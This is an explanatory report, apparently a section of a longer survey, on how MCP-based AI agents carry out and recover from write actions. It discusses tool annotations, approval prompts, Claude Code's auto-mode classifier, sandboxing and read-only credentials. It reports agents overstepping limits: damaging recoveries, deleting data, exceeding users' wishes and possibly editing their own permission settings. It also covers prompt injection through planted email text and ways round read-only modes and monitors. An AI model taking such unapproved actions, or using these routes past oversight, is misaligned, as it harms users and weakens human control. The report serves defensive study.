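Waiting longer before checking helps if the possible delay is short and known. When Li let the delay vary between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs. A lookup that misses recent changes can be worse than no lookup. Agents duplicated about 30% of the writes that they could look up but not safely repeat, compared with 13% of those they had no way to look up, because they usually asked a simulated human operator about the latter.

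A more dependable solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. When Li gave every write tool this option, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

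A system can prevent duplicate requests without establishing what happened to the first one. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system that kept its protection against duplicates but no longer checked on unfinished actions after a crash. The system still prevented duplicates but left the outcomes of those actions uncertain.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures that arose naturally, unlike Li's artificial faults. They used recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps. If the code crashes partway through, its earlier writes have already taken effect, but the agent sees an error and usually rewrites the whole block.

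The researchers replayed 200 such episodes and compared the state of the apps before and after. They could judge 143 confirmed cases in which some writes had gone through before the crash. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of those, or an estimated 24.6% after adjusting for the sampling method (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). None of these agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run. Twenty had duplicated something, four had deleted data and six had made a new wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product.

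Most of the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and many of the models were old, so the percentage may not apply to current agents in other settings. Some of the wrong changes could have been ordinary planning mistakes. But the mix of errors suggests that checking for repeats would not be enough. A simple rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm.

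The two studies differ on whether an agent can manage its own idempotency keys. In Li's tests, agents that had attached a key to a slow request reused it in 432 of 434 retries. In a trial by Trofimov and Novikov with 17 episodes and one small model, the model kept generating new identifiers for the same action, and harm did not fall. It is safer for the host to assign the key and keep it fixed across retries, because reuse then doesn't depend on which model the user has chosen.

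### Compensating for a write

Unlike a file edit, many writes outside the user's own machine cannot be exactly undone. The agent can only compensate with another write, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email correcting an earlier one.

A refund can return the balance to €1,000, but the account history now has two more entries, and the user was without the money in the meantime. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Cancelling a booking may recover none of the money, as with the non-refundable flight.

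Compensation also doesn't undo what people have already done in response to a write. If an agent emails a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have ordered materials. Withdrawing the offer doesn't cancel that order, and the agent may never learn that it exists. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only protection for such writes is to control when outsiders can first see them.

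Finally, compensation is itself a write. A refund request can time out like the payment before it, leaving the agent with a second uncertain outcome. An agent also needs to know which of its writes took effect, or it may remove things it never created. In three of the AppWorld recoveries, the agent emptied a shopping cart of items that were there before it started.

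## What servers declare about their tools

A host needs information about what a tool does before it retries a call that timed out or lets a deletion run without asking the user. It has access only to the definition that the server sends, not to the tool's code, so MCP lets the server's developer add annotations to the definition. According to MCP Blog (2026), Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote this change, which came with the specification's 26 March 2025 revision.

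One annotation is a display title. The other four are behaviour hints, which the developer can set to true or false or leave out.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the approval step if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True | Warn the user before the call if true |
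| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the result for planted text if true |

When a developer leaves out a hint, its default applies. A host that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that can write, destroy data, do more damage if repeated and interact with external entities. According to the Model Context Protocol, `destructiveHint` matters only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool can't destroy data.

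### Labelling the five mail tools

A developer who follows the official wording closely would label the mail tools like this, assuming again that `read_message` leaves the unread mark alone:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_messages` | True | Not needed | Not needed | True |
| `read_message` | True | Not needed | Not needed | True |
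| `create_draft` | False | False | False | False |
| `send_message` | False | False | False | True |
| `trash_message` | False | True | True | False |

`destructiveHint` is true for `trash_message` and false for `send_message`, which is backwards for most users. The values depend on whether a tool removes something, not on whether anyone can undo it. A host that asks the user only before destructive calls would ask before moving a message to the trash but not before sending one. The developer can prevent this by leaving `destructiveHint` out of `send_message`, so that it defaults to true.

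The two reading tools get `openWorldHint: true` because strangers write much of the email they return. A developer could justify setting it to `false`, since a mailbox is a closed set of data, but the host would then have less reason to check the plumber's invoice for planted text. What counts as "outside" also depends on where the server runs. Model Context Protocol notes that it could mean everything beyond the user's machine or only what is beyond a company's network.

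Developers also disagree about whether overwriting data is destructive. The MCP Blog lists it as destructive, along with deleting. But the documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, sets `destructiveHint` to false in its example of a tool that updates a record, although an update usually replaces the old value.

### Whether a host can believe a hint

The developer writes the hints, the server sends them, and nobody checks them in between. When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he thought the information would be very useful "if it could be trusted", but wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

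As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The reference page for the C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

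This leaves open which servers a host should trust. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely on its own labels. Elsewhere, most clients trust a server because the user installed it, according to Model Context Protocol. A user who installs a server from an unknown developer therefore accepts that developer's labels too.

The cautious defaults make the objection stronger. If a host already assumes the worst about every tool, `destructiveHint: true` gives it no new information. Only hints that differ from the defaults can change its behaviour, and all of them, such as `readOnlyHint: true`, are reasons to be less careful. Those are the hints a dishonest developer would want to fake. Warnings help only in a host that ignores the defaults and otherwise lets calls through. In practice, a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined.

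### How many tools have hints

The largest count comes from Trofimov and Novikov. They copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool lists of all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any tool. About half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

Developers had set at least one hint on 74.0% of these tools and all four on 61.7%. However, one publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one, mostly with the same values. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four.

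Afsar found fewer hints on local servers. Of the 2,766 tools on the randomly drawn servers that started, 58.8% had no hints. In the same test on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had none. Afsar thinks the difference arises because developers of reference servers do label their tools, so a curated sample makes the ecosystem look better labelled than it is.

A third count, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

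| Sample | Tools | Share with any hint or annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Hand-picked local servers | About 200 | 58.5% |
| Randomly drawn local servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| The taint-vulnerability study | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The samples differ too much to give a single rate for MCP as a whole. The two counts that drew on the registry without hand-picking servers suggest that, excluding the largest publisher, roughly half of tools have a hint.

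Of the 194 servers in Afsar's study that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. The most likely explanation is that developers make one decision about annotations for the whole server, though Afsar did not test this. A host that applied the defaults would have to treat every tool on those 122 servers as possibly destructive, including tools that only search. Its users would see many unnecessary confirmation prompts, which gives the host's developers a reason not to apply the defaults.

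### Few tools declare that they are destructive

In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 65.8% of tools have a value for `destructiveHint`, but most of those also have `readOnlyHint` set to true, which makes the value meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` value that applies, and about three quarters of these are declared non-destructive. The tools declared destructive make up 3.1% of all tools. Removing the largest publisher barely changes the two overall figures, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

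Probably far more than 3.1% of tools are destructive. Yao and colleagues read the code of registry servers and estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, while another 20% have only the label. These estimates are uncertain (the 95% intervals are 43–88% and 6–44%) because a few repositories strongly influence them. The default counts an unlabeled tool as destructive, so a missing label isn't a false one, but a host that ignores the default gives the user no warning.

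Some labels are wrong. Among the destructive tools that Yao and colleagues' first scan flagged, an estimated 5.4% were labeled read-only or non-destructive and ran without a person's confirmation in the server. Including tools that the scan did not flag raises the estimate to at least 10.6%. These developers were not necessarily all careless or dishonest, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, while a developer who follows MCP's wording could label a sending tool non-destructive, as in the table of mail tools above.

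### Descriptions that do not match the code

A model chooses a tool mainly by its plain-language description, not its hints. The developer also writes the description, and nobody has to check it. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program collected each tool's code, including the functions it called up to three levels down. It then asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code were consistent and, separately, whether they were inconsistent, because a question's wording can sway a model's answer. If the two answers disagreed, a further prompt decided between them.

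The program found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), spread over 775 servers (35% of the total). Of these servers, 183 had three or more mismatches each and together accounted for 60% of the cases. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

The true share is probably a little higher. Two of the researchers checked 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and a third settled their disagreements. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. If the same error rates hold for all 17,030 tools that had descriptions, about 2,200 (13%) are inconsistent. This correction is rough because the check found only five missed cases.

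Most of the mismatches have little to do with write access. In 35% of cases, the description mainly overstated what the tool could do, which wastes the agent's time but doesn't necessarily cause damage. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data, sending data to an outside service or using a lot of resources, were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools. These make up under 3% of the tools with descriptions.

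A few individual cases are more worrying than the percentages:

- A tool for submitting orders to an exchange had a description saying that the user would have to approve each order first. The code submitted the order directly.
- A tool for running SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database ran any statement and saved the changes.
- A tool for converting "local" PDF files uploaded them to an external service.

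The exchange tool's false description could do more harm than no description. An agent that had learned to confirm orders with its user might skip that step because it expected the tool to prompt for confirmation.

Shi and colleagues did not establish which developers meant to mislead. They point out that descriptions also become inaccurate when developers change the code without updating the text, or leave out defaults and effects. Hints can go out of date in the same way. If the developer of the mail server later makes `read_message` mark messages as read, `readOnlyHint: true` becomes inaccurate unless someone changes it.

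### What an accurate hint leaves out

A hint doesn't restrict what a tool can do, even when it is accurate. A tool with `readOnlyHint: true` can still delete files, and neither the protocol nor the host would stop it. For anyone who needs a guarantee, Model Context Protocol's guidance is to use network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Hints also don't make a model better at resisting prompt injection. At most, the host can use them to become stricter after the agent has used a tool that returns text from strangers.

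A hint also describes the tool, not the particular call. A tool that accepts any SQL statement is marked `readOnlyHint: false` whether the agent uses it to read data or delete it. Hints are therefore least informative for general-purpose tools such as shells and browsers.

The hints offer very little help in recovering from failed writes. Trofimov and Novikov compared them with what a host would need to prevent each of the eight anomalies in their catalogue. The hints helped with only one, the duplicated effect, and only partly, because `idempotentHint` asserts that a repeat is safe but doesn't supply an idempotency key. No hint specifies how to check whether a payment went through, or which call would refund it. A developer can provide these features through ordinary tools and arguments, but the host then has to learn how they work separately for each tool.

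Finally, the danger often comes from a combination of tools. To spot the lethal trifecta, a host would have to know which tools read private data, which return strangers' text and which can send data out. No hint covers private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish between the other two. It is true for both `read_message`, which can bring in an attacker's text, and `send_message`, which can send out the user's data.

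### Proposals for further hints

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to fill this last gap. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project listed five. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one on trust and sensitivity, based on problems they met when running MCP in their own products. Another would add a broad set of annotations for governance and user experience, and the other three would each add a single hint: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

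The maintainers have deliberately been slow to add hints. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because he couldn't see how it would change a client's behaviour. The maintainers now suggest asking how each new hint would change what a client does, and whether the hint is useful if the host doesn't trust the server. They also point out that a company running both the host and the server can already attach its own labels to a tool. Ordinary hosts would not recognise these labels, but the company could show that they work before proposing them to everyone.

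A group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare, among others, now considers the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four draft proposals on the group's agenda. Two are the trust and governance proposals. The other two concern checks on a call before it runs and developers' preferences about which model should use a tool. The group can only recommend changes, which must then go through the project's ordinary proposal process.

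It is also discussing whether a tool's labels should be able to change from call to call, and whether results should carry labels too. Either change would address a weakness of the present hints. With the first, a SQL tool could declare one statement read-only and the next destructive. With the second, a mail server could mark the impostor's invoice as a stranger's text without marking the user's own notes. Both would still depend on the server labeling honestly.

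WebMCP, a related scheme that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser, already has one of the labels missing from MCP. According to Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, it has a `readOnly` hint and also an `untrustedContent` hint for tools whose output may include text from other people. MCP itself could not add new hints before the next revision of its specification.

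## Who approves a write before it happens

The MCP specification recommends that a person decide whether a particular write, such as a deletion or an email, goes ahead. It states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and that applications should show confirmation prompts. The specification uses "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MUST" for requirements, so a host that never asks for approval does not break the protocol.

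### Two places to ask

A tool call passes through the host and then the server, and either can pause it to ask the user.

The host can show the user an approval prompt before it forwards the call. In the plumber example, the model writes a call to `send_message`, the host shows the recipient and the text, and the call reaches the mail server only if the user allows it. A host can do this for any tool without support from the server.

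The server can use elicitation to send the user a question through the host and hold the email until the user answers. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers: accept, decline, and cancel, where cancel means the user closed the question without choosing.

Elicitation works only if the host supports it. The host declares its support with each request, and a server must not send a question that the host can't show. The specification requires servers to handle a missing answer, but it doesn't say whether they should then carry out the action or refuse. The server also can't see whether the host has already asked the user. The result therefore depends on how the host and the server happen to combine:

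| Host prompts before calls | Host relays the server's questions | Server that goes ahead if it can't ask | Server that refuses if it can't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The user answers twice | The user answers twice |
| Yes | No | The user answers once | The server refuses, even if the user approved |
| No | Yes | The user answers once | The user answers once |
| No | No | The action runs and nobody is asked | The server refuses |

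Yao and colleagues describe a server in the official registry whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user first, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. By default, the coding agent Cline, the chat application LibreChat and two software kits for building agents neither relay such questions nor ask the user before a tool call, so the model can delete the database without anyone's approval.

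Developers of MCP servers and clients often expect the other side to ask for approval before a write. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, skip its confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Developers of software kits leave approval to whoever builds an application with the kit.

### How often servers ask

Yao and colleagues estimated how many destructive tools have any confirmation of their own. From 17,554 repositories in the official registry, they took the 200 with the most stars and another 800 at random. A program flagged 1,995 tools in this sample as possibly destructive. Two language models read the code for 366 of these, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 269 destructive. The program had missed most destructive tools, so the estimates also use the 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full.

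The tiers describe what happens under the server's default settings:

| Tier | What stands between the call and the action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, not even a destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | A destructive label only | 20% |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host can't relay it | 0.2% |
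| T4 | A question to the user, and the tool refuses without an answer | 0.5% |

Of the destructive tools, 90% have no confirmation by the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). These are the tools in T0 and T1. The combined share is more stable than the split between the two tiers, and stays between 87% and 91% when any one of the repositories with missed tools is left out. Two people independently labelled 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on the tier of 58.

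A T2 confirmation doesn't involve a person. In the notes experiment, even DeepSeek's model, which never obeyed the planted instruction, set the confirmation flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without checking with the user. The user had asked for the deletion, so this did no harm, but the flag would not have caught a misread request.

The shares for T3 and T4 are probably too low, because they count only tools that the program flagged. Yao and colleagues read all 36 repositories in the sample that mention elicitation and found 178 tools that ask the user before a destructive action, of which the program had flagged 44. But those 178 tools come from only 21 of the 1,000 repositories.

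Of these tools, 168 ask the user for approval by default. If the host can't relay the request, 38 don't act, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a flag that the model can set instead. So 130 of the 168 can act without an answer from the user.

### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, including 16 software kits. They used AI coding agents to trace what each host's code does with an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation.

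| Default before an ordinary tool call | Applications | Software kits |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Uses the server's hints to decide whether to ask | 1 | 0 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven that ask for approval include the editors Visual Studio Code and Zed. The 32 with no approval step include Cline, LibreChat and the workflow tool n8n. Only six of the 32 show the user a server's questions by default. Twelve of the 16 kits let a developer add an approval step, but none turns one on by default.

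The tracing seems reliable. A second agent from a different company checked 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. Yao and colleagues also ran seven hosts, which behaved as expected from the code except for one that did not yet support elicitation.

They then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether anything enforced approval. Nothing enforced it in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, or in 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts. Among the pairs with applications, the host's prompt covered 31.9%, and the server asked the user in 2.9%. Because servers rarely asked, the 60.7% is close to the share of applications with no approval step (16 of 25, or 64%).

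Whether a pair runs unapproved depends almost entirely on the host, so the share that does depends on which hosts are in the sample. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, lowers the share from 60.7% to 47.5%. If none of the pairs with these seven ran unapproved, the figure would be almost the same (25 × 60.7% ÷ 32 ≈ 47.4%). Yao and colleagues took the defaults for these seven from product documentation, not code.

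Neither figure is the share of real tool calls that run without approval, because each host counts equally no matter how many people use it, and users can make the default settings stricter or looser.

### A larger count of applications

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) covered far more hosts in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They collected 1,723 applications from GitHub with at least ten stars each, and had GPT-5 mini read up to 20 relevant files from each. Of the 1,714 they could classify, 638 (37.2%) have a step that blocks a tool call until the user responds.

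An approval step is present in 37.2% of pairs and absent in 60.7%. The closest comparison is with Yao and colleagues' 25 applications, eight of which (32%) prompt by default under fixed rules. One application more or less would change that figure by four points, so it hardly differs from 37.2%.

The two studies count different things. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code, whether or not it is on by default. They report that the chat application 5ire, for example, asks before each call and lets the user choose "always", "never" or "only once". Yao and colleagues record 5ire as having no approval step by default. Most likely, the feature exists but is off in a new installation, though the two studies may also have read different versions of the application.

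Only 68.7% of the programs in the larger sample are assistants for end users. The rest are tools for building and testing AI systems, or infrastructure for running servers, where an approval step may be of little use. Including them lowers the figure, while counting approval steps that are switched off raises it.

### The cost of asking more often

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table gives shares of pairs that include one of the 25 open-source applications. "Harmless" tools are those the program flagged as possibly destructive but the models judged not to be.

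| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Destructive tool refuses to run | User has to approve a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (current defaults) | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a hint marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user has answered the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

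Relaying questions achieves little because so few servers send any. Having servers refuse unapproved calls would stop them all, but it would make most destructive tools unusable in most applications. Some refusals would come after the user had already approved the call in the host's own prompt, which the server can't see. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains approval, so that servers would need to refuse only when nobody has asked the user.

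Prompting for every tool not marked as safe cuts unapproved pairs from 60.7% to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, a hint declares the tool read-only or non-destructive. But prompts for harmless tools rise from 32.5% to 82.6% of pairs, and that figure excludes tools that never looked dangerous, such as searches.

The plumber task takes three calls. If the mail server's developer set no hints, the host would prompt before searching, reading and sending. If the developer followed the official wording of the hints, which makes `send_message` non-destructive, the host would prompt for none of them. A host that skips the prompt only for read-only tools would prompt once, before sending the email, but it would also prompt before saving a draft.

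### How carefully people answer

An extra prompt helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they approve carelessly, since most prompts probably concern safe commands.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved commands. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than at work, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval prompts. But the decline over a session fits what people in other studies report about themselves.

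In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, which suggests that a host could keep users more attentive by not asking about reads.

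In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people use agents, though a survey can't show what causes it.

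Users can't always tell from an approval prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and counts the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

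People outside software may find technical prompts even harder, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used plain language. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those overreaching actions.

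That isn't an error rate, because some participants probably welcomed the extra help. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the trip only 21%. The participants were also better placed to notice a problem than Anthropic's testers, since they had nothing else to do and saw only 18 prompts.

### Ways to ask less often

Yan also tested rules that users set in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but 60% of the actions beyond the task went through, compared with 40% when people decided on each action individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of those actions. Setting the rules also took time, so the total time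 saved was too small to be reliable.

Another approach is to require approval depending on where the agent writes. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, the agent by default reads freely and edits files in the user's project folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else or submitting a computing job. The developers require approval for writes to the user's other files because an agent could otherwise edit its own permission settings.

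The automated check in Claude Code's Auto mode is a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Everything else, including calls to outside tools, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

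The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results of those calls, so an instruction planted in an email can't reach it directly. This also leaves it without some of the facts it needs to judge a call. If the user says "reply to the plumber", the classifier receives the address the agent is writing to but not the search result it came from, so it can't tell whether the address is the plumber's.

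In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It did less well on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, letting through about nine (17%). With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In those misses, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

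Anthropic considers this a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn prompts off, and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. The first case is common, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A classifier that reads only the command can miss what the command does, just as a person can. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of the changes. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a program, `tool`. Auto mode allowed it, but the program also overwrote part of the project's source code. The report showed the overwritten file, so the new system blocked the command, and the agent deployed the project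 safely by another route. A decision typically took about three seconds, no longer than without the report.

That example is one of two that the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how often such reports help. The reports should matter most for shell commands and scripts. A `send_message` call already contains the recipient and the text.

### Sandboxing instead of prompts

According to Model Context Protocol, developers who build autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, while companies that adopt MCP want more detailed hints. The developers have a strong argument, because a sandbox limits even damage that nobody foresaw, which a prompt can't do, and it works as well on the hundredth command as on the first.

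The deletion of 48,218 live files described earlier fits this argument. A prompt would probably have shown a routine command to clear a test folder, and many users would have approved it. A sandbox without access to the live files would have prevented the loss. Practitioners seem to agree. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment.

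The argument is weaker when the agent's job is to change something outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. A mail agent has to reach the mailbox, and a sandbox that allows `send_message` will let through an email to the impostor as well as one to the real plumber. A prompt before that call gives the user a chance to notice the wrong address.

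## Limiting what an agent can change

Some limits on what an agent's calls can do are set in advance, so unlike approval prompts, they work equally well when nobody is supervising the agent. The strictest prevent all writes, and the loosest allow any write that fits the user's request. Each limit is enforced at a particular place, such as the server, the service behind it or the network, and fails if the agent can get the same result another way.

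### Leaving write tools out

A model can't call `send_message` if the server doesn't list it. The software company Considus makes a server for Proton Mail with three settings: `readonly` offers no tools that change mail or files, `organise` adds filing, labelling and drafting but leaves out the five tools that send email, and `full` offers everything. According to Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), removing a tool is safer than refusing a call to it, because an attacker can use planted text to argue against a refusal.

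GitHub's server has a read-only mode, in which GitHub says the agent can read issues, pull requests and code but can't push changes. Users can also choose individual tools by name. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* quotes the code, which drops every tool whose `readOnlyHint` isn't true. The mode therefore removes unlabelled tools even if they only read data, but it would keep a write tool mislabelled as read-only.

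About 17% of users had the mode on in March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. Many people install the server to open issues and pull requests, so leaving the mode off isn't necessarily careless. At the time, no host let users filter tools by their hints, so users depended on each server to offer such a mode.

A server's read-only switch can be broken. GitHub server developer SamMorrowDrums reported in March 2026, in *feat(http): enforce static CLI flags as upper bound for per-request filtering*, that the server ignored its `--read-only` flag when run over HTTP. Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026) describes a similar bug in the server of the database company Neon. The code always set the read-only flag to false, so users with read-only tokens still got tools such as `delete_branch`. In both cases, a user could have spotted the problem by looking at the list of tools in the host.

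Some users never see the option to limit an agent to read-only access. The server from Supabase, a database company, supports a read-only mode, but one customer complained that Claude's official Supabase connector gave Claude write access to every project in the organisation.

### Why removing tools does little while a shell remains

The coding agent in *Reachability, Not Observation* could produce five of ten kinds of effect through its shell alone. Yoshiaki Takashita, who ran the study, also worked out whether the agent could still produce each effect if it kept the shell but lost every other tool that offered that effect.

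With only the shell left, the agent kept five of its ten effects: writing files, starting programs, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets stored in the environment. It could no longer change an outside service, publish, contact a person, start another agent or schedule a later action, but only because the shell had no credentials for them. Removing just the shell would have taken away only the ability to read secrets, because other tools covered the rest.

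The count comes from one session with one agent, which classified its tools from their descriptions, and it ignores any approval prompts. Still, the reasoning applies to any agent with a shell. For example, removing `send_message` doesn't stop the agent from sending email if the shell can still read a mail token.

### Cloudflare's WriteGuard

A company with many servers can switch tools off centrally. Cloudflare built WriteGuard for its own servers, and it gives every tool a risk tier and an on/off setting. WriteGuard was in private beta when InfoQ (2026) covered it in August.

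| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues, view a proposed code change |
| Minimal impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read |
| Contained write | Add a comment, update a field on an issue |
| Critical | Merge code, start a production deployment, delete records in bulk |

Roe-Meschke and Johnson trace three calls to Cloudflare's GitLab server. A request to view a code change passes through unchanged. When an agent posts a comment, WriteGuard adds a label showing that an agent wrote it and logs the call. Merging is in the critical tier and is switched off, so WriteGuard blocks the call before the server's code runs and records the attempt. The tiers reflect Cloudflare's judgement. Its example configuration puts sending email in the contained tier, although Kovalenko and Redchych would call it destructive.

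The labels help people undo an agent's mistakes. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer whose agent wrongly closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon while he is closing others by hand. The agent uses his account, so the ticketing system records every change under his name, and without labels nobody can tell which ones to reverse. Cloudflare chose not to give agents separate accounts because that would mean managing a second set of permissions.

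Cloudflare also didn't want to rely on prompts in the host, because they vary between products and users can turn them off. A control on the server avoids both problems, but PPC Land points out that it protects only the servers that implement it. An agent with a GitLab token in its shell could merge the code without going through WriteGuard.

Cloudflare says the product keeps write tools off until the customer allows them, including tools that a server's developer adds later. This addresses a problem raised in the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026): a server that a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities without anyone approving the change.

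### Read-only credentials and database roles

When an MCP server uses a read-only credential, the service behind it rejects writes. The limit therefore holds even if the server has a bug or an attacker steals the credential.

A PostgreSQL MCP server from AWS had a read-only mode that inspected each SQL statement and rejected forbidden ones. On 4 September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so a crafted statement could modify data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse flaw involving `COPY ... TO PROGRAM`, which passes a query's result to a program on the database's machine. If the server had connected to a self-managed database with an over-privileged account, an attacker could use this statement to run operating-system commands even in read-only mode.

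AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7, but calls a restricted database account the strongest control. To read data, the account needs permission only to connect and to select from the tables the agent uses. The database then rejects a harmful statement that the server's filter misses. Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a read-only database user. Supabase recommends turning this mode on by default.

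Some services don't offer a narrow enough credential. Gmail, for example, has no draft-only scope. According to the NSA, many MCP servers don't check who is calling, and those that do often don't separate permission to read from permission to create, update or delete.

A read-only credential also does not prevent data leaks, so AWS's advice to grant access only to the tables the agent needs is useful even when the agent can't write.

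### Drafts instead of sending, trash instead of deletion

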